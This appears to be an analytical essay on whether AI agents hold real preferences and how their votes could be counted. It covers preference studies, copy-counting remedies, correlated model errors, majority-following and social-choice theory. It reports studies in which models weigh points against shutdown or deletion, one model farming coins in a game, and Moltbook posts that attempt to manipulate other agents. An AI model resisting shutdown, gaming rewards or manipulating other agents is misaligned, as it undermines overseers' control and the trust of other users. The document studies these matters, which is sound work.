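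In some sessions all the rooms were free. In others, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the room of criticism cost 2, from a budget of 200. In a third set, the rooms paid coins for entry, 2 for the favourite and 20 for the criticism. The table gives the average share of letters that each model read in its favourite room, where 25% would mean no preference. (The last figure is calculated from the average number of letters read.)

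| Model | Free | Favourite costs most | Favourite pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | About 20% |

Opus 4 acted on its stated preferences, and largely continued to when this was expensive. Sonnet 4 did so only when the rooms were free. Sonnet 3.7 named favourite subjects, but its behaviour showed almost no preference for them. In the sessions that paid coins, it spent most of its time collecting them by walking in and out of the room of criticism.

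A 25% share of visits to the favourite room seems to be weaker evidence of a strong preference than the study suggests. The study argues that a tenfold difference in price could be expected to bring those visits close to zero, but nobody told the agents what the coins were for, and a coin with no use isn't much of a cost. An agent also paid only when it entered a room, so it could have spent 20 coins and read all 20 letters on its favourite subjects. Sonnet 4 didn't understand this, and Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of money when it hadn't. Their choices may reflect confusion about the rules as much as the strength of a preference.

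*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) used a simpler game. A model picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points, but picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, at a level from 0 to 10. A model that weighs points against shutdown should take the 3 points when the level is low and give them up once the level is high enough. In one version there is no penalty, and picking 2 earns the model free time instead.

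Across eight models and six versions of the game, Mikaelson and colleagues found a coherent trade-off in only 5 of 48 cases. In 26 cases there was no trade-off, and in 17 it was weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up the points more often as restrictions on its abilities became more severe. Claude Opus 4.1 largely ignored the other penalties but gave up the points at any level of deletion above zero, which looks more like an automatic response to deletion than like weighing it against the points.

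The count of five is probably too low. The classification requires a steady change, so it rates Claude Sonnet 4.5's response to restrictions as weak, although that model went from always taking the 3 points to never taking them. More seriously, the prompt tells the model that its goal is to get as many points as possible, so a model that always picks 3 may care about shutdown but be following instructions. The game also measures stated preferences, since no model really loses anything.

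An agent could also avoid shutdown just to keep scoring points. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore repeated the game and told the models it was the final round. The models' responses didn't fit a purely strategic explanation, but they didn't form a clear alternative pattern either.

An AI agent's preference could be imitated even if it weakens as it becomes more expensive, as one would expect of a real preference. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports that language models preferred a safe option when it was in a currency that people reportedly prefer. They chose it less often as the preference became more expensive, and only 17% of the simulated agents still chose it when doing so would have halved the expected value.

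A clear trade-off would especially support Hausman's account, because a preference in his sense is a total comparative evaluation, which has to weigh everything that matters. Of the results so far, Opus 4's behaviour in the four rooms comes closest to such a trade-off, though the coins may have meant nothing to it.

### Changes of context, character and training

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* also had models rate themselves on a 42-statement questionnaire about well-being, with total scores ranging from 42 to 294. The researchers repeated it with irrelevant additions to the prompt. Claude Opus 4 averaged 178 with no addition and between 194 and 204 with each of the five additions. The largest change came from asking for the answer in a code block. Sonnet 3.7's average rose from 210 to 253 when it first had to rate a fictional conversation between two anxious friends.

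People's answers to surveys also depend on their mood and on earlier questions, so the anxious friends might affect a person too. It is much harder to explain why a code block would change anyone's sense of purpose. Within each condition, a model's answers were still mostly consistent, even though each statement went to a separate instance. The models apparently had several coherent ways of describing themselves, and a trivial change of format could switch them from one to another. Before trusting a ranking of jobs, the company should test it with the different instructions, tools and output formats that its agents use.

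As earlier sections described, a model's ranking of tasks can reverse when it plays an evil character, although activity along the same internal direction tracks both rankings. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports that changing that activity in Gemma-3-27B also changed the model's choices. Representationalists should find this result more persuasive than any of the behavioural ones, because it identifies an internal state that tracks the preference and helps cause the choice.

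The reversal counts as a failure if the voter is the instance or the model, but not if the voter is the character, because a new character is a new voter and may well have different preferences. In either case, whoever writes the prompt can change the result of the vote by assigning the agents a different character.

Further training can change a model's preferences even when the training documents don't mention them. *Social Priors* describes an experiment in which researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents about why people use AI. In one set of more than 12,000 documents, users mostly wanted to exploit others. The researchers then used the forced-choice method of Wang and colleagues to measure the models' preferences between tasks that benefit different people. The original model's preference for helping the user over a third party was 1.57 on the study's scale, compared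 with 0.15 after training on the documents about exploitative users. The pattern was less clear in a second model, OLMo-3.1.

The preference seems not to have survived training, but training may instead have changed Qwen's beliefs about users. It changed what Qwen stated about them as well as which tasks it chose. Someone who likes helping people will also become less eager to help if she comes to believe that most of those who ask her are crooks, even though her basic preference hasn't changed. To test this explanation, one could tell the retrained model that a particular user is honest and check whether its preference for helping that user returns. In a different task from the same study, the model attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, and evidence about a user's earlier requests did little to change its judgement.

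None of these experiments shows whether a preference lasts through a long job. The sessions with the four rooms took at most 20 minutes, and the other tests mostly consisted of single answers. If fresh instances of X keep choosing A, that disposition will last as long as the weights do, but a single instance may not still favour A after two days of working on A.

### Developers' own reports

Anthropic publishes tests of its models' preferences in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos report revealed preferences along five dimensions of a task: how helpful, harmful, difficult and urgent it is, and how much agency it gives the model. Anthropic has also acted on its research into model welfare by giving Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a tool for ending abusive conversations, as *Probing the Preferences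 of a Language Model* notes.

One caveat is that Anthropic is testing its own model. It trains Claude's character, decides which preferences to measure, and can train the next version differently if it dislikes the results. It may benefit if Claude appears to enjoy being helpful, and be embarrassed if Claude appears to dislike its work. This doesn't show that the results are wrong, but outsiders need to repeat the tests with their own tasks.

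Wang and colleagues partly provide such a check, since their 20 models included four versions of Claude. Across providers, models favoured questions where they could be very helpful and avoided those with a high risk of harm. Both tendencies fit what developers train for, so they are the study's least surprising results. Outsiders can't easily find out where the other preferences come from. Wang and colleagues had no access to the models as they were before the final stages of training. Developers do, and could publish how the rankings changed at each stage.

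### Is a trained preference the agent's own?

Even if X passes all three checks, a sceptic can object that X prefers A only because its developer trained it to, so the preference is really the developer's.

An outside cause doesn't disqualify a preference. If it did, nobody would have preferences of their own, because people get their tastes from their genes, parents, schools and friends. A woman who loves the violin because her parents made her practise every day still loves it, and we would still count her vote on the orchestra's next programme as her own.

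The sceptic has a stronger argument in how much control a developer has. Emma's maker edits and retests her until she gives the answers the maker wants. Parents can't do this with a child, and children also learn from people their parents never chose. If the developer of X trained it towards a chosen ranking of jobs A, B and C, X might still have a preference, but the company would mainly learn from the ten ballots what the developer wanted.

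Many of the preferences that Wang and colleagues found don't seem to be of this kind. Developers make money when models do tedious work for customers, so they have little reason to train models to avoid it. They also have no obvious reason to train models to dislike real estate. Wang and colleagues call such preferences emergent, meaning that the aims of training don't easily explain them, and compare them to individual people's private preferences.

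Even if nobody intended a model to dislike boring work, it may have picked up that dislike from the enormous amount of human writing it learned from, much of which contains complaints about such work. But children pick up attitudes from the people around them in much the same way, so this origin doesn't clearly make the preference any less the model's own. It does make it less likely that the model's vote expresses the developer's preference.

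The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested another test, which is roughly that a desire is fully a person's own if she also wants to be moved by it. An addict may crave a drug and wish that he didn't, while the violinist is glad that she loves music. The company could tell X how it came to favour job A and ask whether it still wants to act on that preference. But training could have produced this answer too. People have the same problem, since upbringing also shapes what they approve of in themselves, but they can compare their upbringing with other people's and argue about it for years. An instance of X has only one conversation in which to do so, with a prompt written by the company.

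## How to count copies and agents that agree

Only model Z ranks C first, and C loses badly. Whoever runs Z can change that by paying for computing time to run more instances, without any agent changing its ranking. With ten extra copies, C wins under plurality by 11 votes to A's 10. With nineteen extra copies, it also wins the Borda count, by 41 points to 40, and beats both A and B head-to-head.

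"One voter, one vote" works among people partly because children take about eighteen years to reach voting age and their parents can't control how they will vote. With AI agents, the same rule would let an operator gain votes by starting more instances, because the operator can start each one in seconds, predict its vote fairly well and delete it after the count.

### What Shulman and Bostrom propose

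In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider digital minds that can be copied and whose interests matter for their own sake. Such minds could soon outnumber humans, and democratic principles would then entitle them to political control, including control over property rights and transfer payments.

Giving copies a lower moral status can't easily solve the problem of how to count them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any arrangement against a principle of non-discrimination, which says that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one was created as a copy.

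Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if humans could multiply as fast as digital minds. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would probably restrict births. Parents might have to post a bond to cover the child's needs, or apply for a permit under a quota. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". For example, people might have to share their own vote with their duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if we would accept such rules for humans, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

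The argument applies equally to humans and machines, which is its main attraction. But a duplicate with a tenth of a vote could complain that it has a whole life at stake and lost most of its vote because of someone else's decision. That complaint would sound odd from a human duplicate, who would remember deciding to make the copies, but an instance of model X has no such memory because the operator made the decision.

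A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out that equal treatment doesn't always mean equal shares. Many countries pay disabled people extra benefits, and few people think this is unfair to everyone else, so a state could pay humans a higher basic income than digital minds that need less. This argument works much less well for votes, because the value of a vote depends on how many other votes there are, whereas a government can pay one group more without making another group's income worthless.

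### Remedies and how to get round them

Independence of clones is a property of voting rules that concerns similar candidates. Suppose seven voters favour A and five favour B. If somebody adds A2, which is almost identical to A, A's supporters may split four to three, and B wins under plurality. A rule that is independent of clones prevents this. It doesn't address copied voters, so a remedy for those has to change who gets a ballot or how much each ballot counts.

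| Remedy | Plurality votes for A, B and C | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per model | 1, 1, 1 | Train a copy of X slightly further and call it a new model |
| One vote per principal | One vote in total, since all twelve agents work for one company | Set up more companies |
| One vote per lineage, meaning all models descended from the same original | 1, 1, 1 if X, Y and Z are unrelated | Hide a model's ancestry, or train a new model on an old one's answers |
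| One vote per original instance, shared with its copies | 1, 1, 1 if each model had one original instance | Hide who made the copies, or delete those that disagree |
| A limit on new copies | 10, 1, 1 | Make the copies before the limit applies, or pay the bond |
| Weights that shrink, with *n* copies getting √*n* votes in total | 3.2, 1, 1 | Pass off copies as unrelated agents |

Counting by model relies on names, and models with different names may not differ much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's text-unicorn with Writer's palmyra-x-v3. On questions that both got wrong, about 22% of the total, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A rule of one vote per model would give them two votes, whatever the reason for their agreement.

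Counting by lineage is harder to evade, because training a model from scratch is expensive. But it misses most of the similarity between models. On one leaderboard in the same study, pairs of models from different companies with different architectures chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time when both were wrong, compared with the 13% expected by chance. Sharing a base architecture added only about 8 percentage points.

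If copies share a vote, their total stays the same however many there are. But deleting copies can still change the result. Suppose Z's operator wants B to win, although Z usually puts C first. The operator could start a hundred copies, keep the few that happen to put B first, and delete the rest. If the deleted copies' shares go to the remaining copies, B gets Z's whole vote. If the shares lapse instead, anyone who can delete a rival's copies can destroy the rival's vote.

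Requiring each voter to post a bond would mostly set a price for votes. A quota on copies would interfere with ordinary work, since companies start new instances all day. Closing the list of voters before anyone knows the options would be less disruptive, although an operator could keep spare copies ready.

The square-root rule reduces the advantage of copying but doesn't remove it. Eleven copies of Z would still beat ten copies of X under plurality, by 3.3 votes to 3.2. Copies can also gain votes by hiding that they are related. Ten copies that pass for two unrelated groups of five get 4.5 votes, and ten that pass for ten unrelated agents get ten.

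Most of these remedies require some way to recognise copies. Voting records don't reliably identify them, because agents that always vote alike may simply agree, and an operator can tell its copies to disagree on votes it doesn't care about. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Such an attack can work without a formal vote. UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) reports a warning in *Science* that coordinated AI personas could create "synthetic consensus" online, making people believe that everyone agrees.

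### When votes are judgements

Before discounting copies, the company should decide what it is counting. If ballots are judgements, the concern is how much information they contain.

Condorcet's jury theorem, the reason for trusting a majority over a single voter, applies only if the voters judge independently. Eleven independent voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 92% of the time. If the eleven are exact copies that always give the same answer, their majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single copy.

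Most groups of agents fall between these extremes. Let *r* be the correlation between two voters' errors. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if both are always right or wrong on the same questions. Suppose a right vote scores 1 and a wrong vote scores 0, and let *v* be the variance of one score. The average of *n* independent scores has variance *v*/*n*. If every pair of voters has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The effective number of votes is then *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance.

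If the ten instances of X have *r* = 0.9, they count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.9), or about 1.10, independent votes. A hundred would count as about 1.11. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that the effective number of votes can't exceed 1/*r*, however many voters one adds.

Suppose Y and Z are independent of X and of each other, and all three are equally accurate. Weighting the ballots by information then reduces A's plurality lead from 10–1 to 1.1–1. A also loses to C in a pairwise comparison, 1.1 to 2, so the majority cycle that appeared when counting by model returns.

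Different models aren't independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Independent voters with the same error rates would have a majority that was right about 94% of the time. On a second set of questions, the best model was right 84.2% of the time and the majority 77.7%.

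This study treated the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators as correct, although people disagree on many of the questions. Models that share a reasonable minority view therefore count as making the same mistake. But models also share mistakes on tests with an answer key. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, yet the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

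Kim and colleagues report that more accurate models also make more similar mistakes. Errors in the answer keys could explain some of this, because good models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. The finding is still discouraging for anyone who hopes that better models will make better juries.

Weighting the votes cleverly doesn't help much. In Kohli's tests, established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real majority and what independent voters would achieve, even with access to the right answers. A company that knows which model is most accurate on similar questions should probably use that model alone. If it doesn't know, a panel is a sensible choice, since panels tend to beat their average member.

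Copies can be useful judges if they have different evidence. If each of the ten instances of X examined the records of a different past job, their errors might be much less correlated, even though they share weights. The company could estimate *r* by asking its agents about earlier jobs whose savings it already knows. It can't estimate *r* from a single vote, because the ten ballots would match whether the agents all made the same mistake or were all right.

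### When votes express interests

Suppose ten of a village's twelve residents want a new well at the same site and give the same reasons in the same words. An engineer assessing whether the site has water should treat this as roughly one opinion, but a council assessing how many people the well would benefit should count ten, because ten people will use it.

If the ballots express the agents' own interests, the correlation between them is irrelevant. Using the effective number here would give a group less weight because its members agree. The relevant number is how many separate holders of interests there are. If each instance of X has its own stake in which job it does, there are ten, and if only the model has a stake, there is one. Shulman and Bostrom leave a version of this question open, noting that an exact copy might be a new person or another instance of the same person. If the copies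 are the same person, making them share a vote takes nothing away from anyone.

Adding up agents' interests requires comparing how much is at stake for each one, which is easier when the agents are identical than when they differ. A commenter on the forum post argues that if we can compare experiences within one mind, we can also compare them between two identical brains. The post's author replies that identical brains in different bodies or surroundings may not feel the same pain. The same doubt might apply to ten instances of X with different prompts, but comparing any of them with an instance of Y is even harder.

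If each instance has interests and everything with interests gets a full vote, an operator can again win a vote by making copies. An operator who starts nineteen copies of Z for this purpose has created nineteen voters whose interests are as real as anyone's. Limiting copying seems fairer here than discounting the copies' votes, because a discount deprives agents that already exist and have as much at stake as the others.

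A society could also protect whoever is outnumbered without giving them extra votes. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that in a vastly richer world, humans with 0.01% of the resources might do over 90% as well as they would with all of them, so guaranteeing them a share could be a good compromise. They acknowledge that it would be difficult to make the guarantee last when its beneficiaries are a small minority.

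### Similar answers and majority-following

Agents may agree because they are alike or because they have seen each other's answers. A secret ballot can prevent only the second.

The best-known evidence that models respond alike to requests with no single right answer comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). *Artificial Hivemind* found that individual models repeat themselves and that different models give very similar answers. In its main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers reportedly formed two clusters, with time as a river and time as a weaver.

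In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute much of this. They repeated the test with 15 newer models and found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, instead of two clusters. They also argue that the original comparison was too easy because its baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. When they compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still passed the original study's threshold for similarity. The pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. Without a human comparison, nobody knows whether people's answers would be much more varied.

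For voting, the concentration on one answer matters more than the number of clusters, and neither side disputes that concentration. The river metaphor appeared in 80.5% of the newer models' answers. Some of the variety came from answers that listed several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, as a plurality ballot would require, the river's share was 85.1%.

Agents can also agree because they follow the majority. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (a 2024 preprint that became a *Science Advances* article in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia randomly gave each agent in a group one of two opinions, with no reason to favour either. At each step, one agent saw a list of everyone else's opinions and chose again.

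For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed the formula ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]. Here *m* is the first opinion's lead as a fraction of the group, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0, an agent chooses at random. At β = 2, an agent that sees a 30 to 20 split joins the larger side about 69% of the time. A group of 50 needs a β of roughly 2 to reach full agreement quickly, and the β needed rises slowly with group size.

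In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. The largest group that could readily agree was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. These models are old, but the more capable ones could generally agree in larger groups, so newer models may well follow majorities at least as strongly.

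Twelve agents that can see each other's ballots could therefore easily become unanimous in choosing one of two equally good jobs, with chance deciding which. Their unanimity would be almost no use as a set of judgements. It might still reflect a preference, since an agent could prefer whichever job the others choose, like someone who will eat at any restaurant as long as the group stays together. That agent's ballot would name a job even though its preference was for agreement. Agents with a firm preference for one job might also resist the majority, but this experiment couldn't test that because its options were interchangeable.

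Agents in a group can also agree on something they would not choose alone. According to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about the published study, the same team found in follow-up work that groups of individually well-behaved agents can unanimously reach a wrong decision.

### Voting on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026, shows how agents vote outside the laboratory. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. Of those comments, 97.3% received no upvotes and only 1,084 received a downvote. On Reddit, downvotes typically make up 10% to 20% of votes.

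Most of the agents run on software that fetches a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and carries it out. The platform's instructions encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but the agents mostly ignored this until upvoting became an explicit step in the checklist. An upvote may therefore show little more than that the agent reached that step.

The votes that agents did cast were very concentrated. The top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, according to an analysis by a different Wang and colleagues cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). Popularity was also a poor sign of quality. *Agents in the Wild*, by Zhang, Mei and colleagues, reports that in the first nine days, posts containing attacks, such as attempts to manipulate other agents, scored six times as high as normal posts.

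It is also hard to say how many voters Moltbook has. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports over two million registered agents, while *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports about 185,000 active ones. If every registered account got one ballot, most ballots would go to inactive agents that someone could activate just to vote.

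The evidence is mixed on whether the agents respond to votes. Li and colleagues checked whether an agent's later posts became more like its popular posts and less like its unpopular ones. The change was no greater than when they shuffled the scores at random. Commenting on a post didn't make an agent's later writing more like that post either, and no agents remained influential for long. But *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and drifted away from their stated personas. Both findings could be right, because an agent can post more and stray from its persona without moving towards what was popular.

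Influence was weak on Moltbook, but agents in the laboratory strongly followed the majority. One likely reason is that the laboratory prompt consisted largely of other agents' opinions, while a Moltbook agent working through its checklist may never see how its earlier posts scored. Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents have no persistent memory between sessions, although Li and colleagues list memory among the platform's features. The company controls what its twelve agents see, so it can stop them from following the majority by leaving the other ballots out of their prompts.

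## Which voting rule the preferences allow

With one vote per model, jobs A, B and C form a majority cycle and tie under the Borda count. The company could try to break the tie with more information, such as how strongly each model prefers its favourite. But a voting rule should use only information that the agents' answers contain, and some rules need much more than others.

### Arrow's theorem

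The cycle is not a fault of the machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) opens with three people whose rankings are exactly those of X, Y and Z, and their majorities form the same cycle. Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't limited to pairwise majorities. With at least two voters and three options, no rule for combining the voters' orderings meets all five of these conditions:

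- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of orderings.
- Social ordering: the result is always an ordering, never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.

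The Borda count always gives an ordering, but it violates independence. Suppose three voters rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. B wins the Borda count with 7 points to A's 6. If C drops out, A wins by 3 votes to 2, although nobody has changed how they rank A and B.

The theorem assumes that each voter submits an ordering, with no information about strength of preference, so it describes the limits of voting among coherent voters. Agents whose answers don't form an ordering add a separate problem. If all twelve agents prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, weak Pareto requires the group to have the same preferences, so even a unanimous group has no ordering.

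Giving every instance a vote removes the cycle only because the ten identical ballots from model X outvote the other two, so the group's ranking always matches X's. If X is really one voter, this is a dictatorship in Arrow's sense.

Arrow wanted a rule that covers every profile because people usually choose the rule before they know the preferences. A company that knows something about the preferences in advance may have an easier problem. Suppose the agents are choosing how many hours to spend on a job. Each agent has an ideal length and, on either side of it, likes a length less the further it is from the ideal. Such preferences are called single-peaked. With an odd number of voters, the median ideal beats every other length in pairwise majority votes, so there is always a winner.

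The rankings of X, Y and Z aren't single-peaked under any ordering of the jobs. If they were, no model would rank the middle job last, but each of the three jobs is some model's last choice.

### Rankings with gaps

If every voter has an ordering, both pairwise comparison and the Borda count are acceptable. Pairwise comparison requires less, since it uses only the order of each pair. The Borda count also uses the number of options a voter ranks between the two. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, describes a weaker version of independence that lets a rule use this number, and the Borda count satisfies it.

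The number of options in between depends on which jobs are on the list. This is a particular worry with language models. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, adding a clearly worse option changed one model's odds between the other two by a factor of about 15. A longer list could therefore change both how the agents vote and how the Borda count scores their votes.

Suppose the small-improvement test shows that the ten instances of X want A most but have no view on how B compares with C. Approval voting seems to suit them because each can approve only A, but it requires a cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable options, which a ranking doesn't provide. The strategic-voting benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues defines a sincere approval ballot as the top half of the voter's ranking, rounded up, so an agent choosing among three jobs approves two. On the original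 twelve ballots, A and B would then tie with eleven approvals each, even though eleven of the twelve agents rank A above B.

Some gaps in an agent's preferences don't fit any approval ballot. An agent might prefer A to B and have no view on how C compares with either. If it approves A and C, the ballot ranks C above B, and if it approves only A, the ballot ranks A above C, though the agent has neither preference.

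The alternative is to count each pair separately and let an agent abstain on any pair where it has no view. If the instances of X abstain on B versus C, A still beats B by 11 to 1 and C by 10 to 2. B and C tie at 1 to 1, so there is no runner-up. This is the right result because only Y and Z had a view about B and C, and they disagreed.

One could instead split each X instance's remaining Borda point equally between B and C. C would then finish second by 8 points to 7, but most of those points come from agents with no view on how B compares with C. It is safer to announce only results that hold however the gaps in the rankings are filled. In computational social choice, an option that wins under every way of filling them is called a necessary winner. A is a necessary winner under both pairwise comparison and the Borda count, but second place depends on how the ten instances of X would have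 ranked B and C.

### Answers that vary

When an agent's answers vary, the right method depends on why. Model X picks A over B 75% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 60%. If X has a settled ranking and sometimes misreports it by accident, the company can take its majority answer for each pair and enter "A over B over C" as its ballot.

If X instead draws a new ranking for each answer, that ballot leaves out the quarter of the draws that put B over A, while an average includes them. As Stanford notes, an option's Borda score is also the number of pairwise contests it wins across all the ballots, so X's choice rates can replace the wins. X then gives A 0.75 + 0.60 = 1.35 points, B 0.25 + 0.70 = 0.95 and C 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70. The total is 3 points, the same as on an ordinary Borda ballot, because an agent has only one vote to divide within each pair, however firmly it answers.

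A lottery is another way to account for variable answers. Under random ballot, the company picks one agent at random, asks it for its first choice and runs that job. Over many decisions, each job's share of wins matches how often the agents put it first. This seems fair for small everyday choices, but a single important decision would depend on luck. The company would also have to ask for first choices directly, since X's pairwise rates don't show how often it puts B or C first.

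Lowering the temperature would make the answers more consistent without making the preference more settled. Yang and colleagues found no temperature setting at which the votes they collected were both varied and human-like.

A voting rule may still pick the same winner when agents vote erratically. *Generative AI voting* (2026), which considers AI assistants that represent people who abstain, argues that fair collective choice is resilient to language models' biases and inconsistencies. That would reassure people who let an AI agent vote for them, but it wouldn't show that the agents have preferences.

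### Why the scores don't add up

Fitted utilities seem able to break the tie between X, Y and Z. In the table, X's scores come from a least-squares fit to the log-odds of its three choice rates. The scores for Y and Z are invented to match their ballots. Every model's lowest score is 0.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Model Y | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Model Z | 1.8 | 0 | 2 |
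| Total of the raw scores | 2.72 | 6.33 | 5.6 |
| Total after rescaling each model from 0 to 1 | 1.9 | 1.36 | 1.6 |

The same answers can make any of the three jobs win, depending on how we combine them. B has the highest raw total, almost entirely because of Y's scores. If we divide each model's scores by its highest score, so that all three models' scores run from 0 to 1, A wins. If we average choice rates instead, and assume that Y and Z choose at exactly the rates their scores predict, C wins with 3.19 points to B's 3.13 and A's 2.69.

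A fitted utility measures a difference in preference relative to the noise in the agent's answers, so Y's wide range doesn't show that Y cares more than X does, as adding the raw scores would assume. If *u* is how much an agent really values an option and *τ* is the amount of noise, the log-odds of picking A over B are (*u*(A) − *u*(B))/*τ*. We can infer only this ratio from the choices. Y's gap of 6 between B and A could come from a strong preference, or from one a quarter as strong in an agent with a quarter of the noise.

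In people, too, the steadiness of a preference differs from its strength. A man with a mild taste for tea may order it every morning for thirty years, while his colleague, who cares much more about which flat she rents, may change her mind five times in a week.

An engineer can change the noise in a language model's answers directly. Suppose Y's scores come from single-word answers at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 2 halves the log-odds, so Y's scores become 0, 3 and 1.8. The raw totals are then 2.72, 3.33 and 3.8, and C wins instead of B. At a temperature of 6, Y's scores would be 0, 1 and 0.6, and A would win. The job the company runs therefore depends on the temperature, though it would be absurd to conclude that Y cares less about its work when the temperature is higher.

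### Comparing strength between voters

Economists have argued about this problem for people since at least the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins held that no observation could show that one person gets more satisfaction from something than another person does. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten doesn't change their choices, but it can change the group's total. Arrow likewise saw no sense in adding one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. He left strength of preference out of his framework because he thought a rule couldn't use it meaningfully.

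Others blame this exclusion for the trouble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amartya Sen took Arrow's theorem to show that satisfactory social choices require more than orderings. He extended Arrow's framework to include preference strengths and comparisons between people. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) says Paul Samuelson's strict standard for meaningful concepts left economists without an accepted language for any utility information richer than what choices reveal. Lehtinen's *A Welfarist Critique of Social Choice Theory* suggests that the theorem may not have far-reaching consequences for democracy, because one of Arrow's conditions may not be acceptable.

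These critics have a point about people, since nearly everyone would agree that a broken leg is worse for one person than a missed bus is for another. John Harsanyi, an economist who defended such comparisons, thought we make them by imagining ourselves in the other person's position, with their tastes. This works as well as it does because people have similar bodies and lives. It is much harder to imagine being model Y and preferring job B, and we don't know whether the model has any experience to imagine.

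So a company that wants to add up scores needs some other reason to think that a point from one voter equals a point from another. There are a few cases where it has one:

- If engineers wrote the agents' objectives, they can stipulate a common scale, as Ephrati and Rosenschein did when they measured worth in moves of a block.
- If the scores are probabilities, 60% has the same meaning from every agent, provided that each agent's confidence matches how often it is right.
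- If the agents are delegates, the company can add up what their principals would pay. The total is then comparable as money, but a rich client may offer more for a small convenience than a poor one can offer for something vital.
- If the agents are instances of one model, researchers can ask them in the same way at the same temperature, so the noise is at least likely to be similar. This is the best case for comparing the agents' own preferences, although different prompts could still make some instances steadier than others.

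None of these covers a sum over X, Y and Z when the scores are supposed to show what the models themselves want.

### Rescaling the scores

A well-known proposal is to rescale every voter's scores to run from 0 to 1. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens, who gave it a set of axioms in 1999, called it relative utilitarianism. It treats voters equally, since nobody can gain influence by having a wider range of scores. Changing Y's temperature would no longer affect the result, because rescaling cancels any number that multiplies all of Y's scores.

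Rescaling treats voters equally, but it doesn't measure how much the outcome matters to them. It assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to every voter, and nobody has shown that this is true of X and Y. If X hardly cares which job it gets, rescaling makes its mild preference count as much as a strong one. Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if well-being were nothing but the satisfaction of preferences, rescaling would be the right way to compare it between people. He found the resulting comparisons so unhelpful ethically that he counted them against that view of well-being.

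Rescaled scores also depend on the list of options. Suppose we add a fourth job, D, that nobody wants. X scores it at −9, while Y and Z score it at 0, the same as the job they like least. X's scores now run from −9 to 0.92, so its rescaled scores for A, B and C are 1, 0.94 and 0.91. The totals become 1.9 for A, 1.94 for B and 2.51 for C, so adding D changes the winner from A to C.

A company can still adopt rescaling as a fairness convention, just as elections give everyone one vote without checking who cares most. It should fix the list of jobs first and describe the totals as the product of a convention. It shouldn't report that the models, taken together, prefer A to C.

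### Strategic voting

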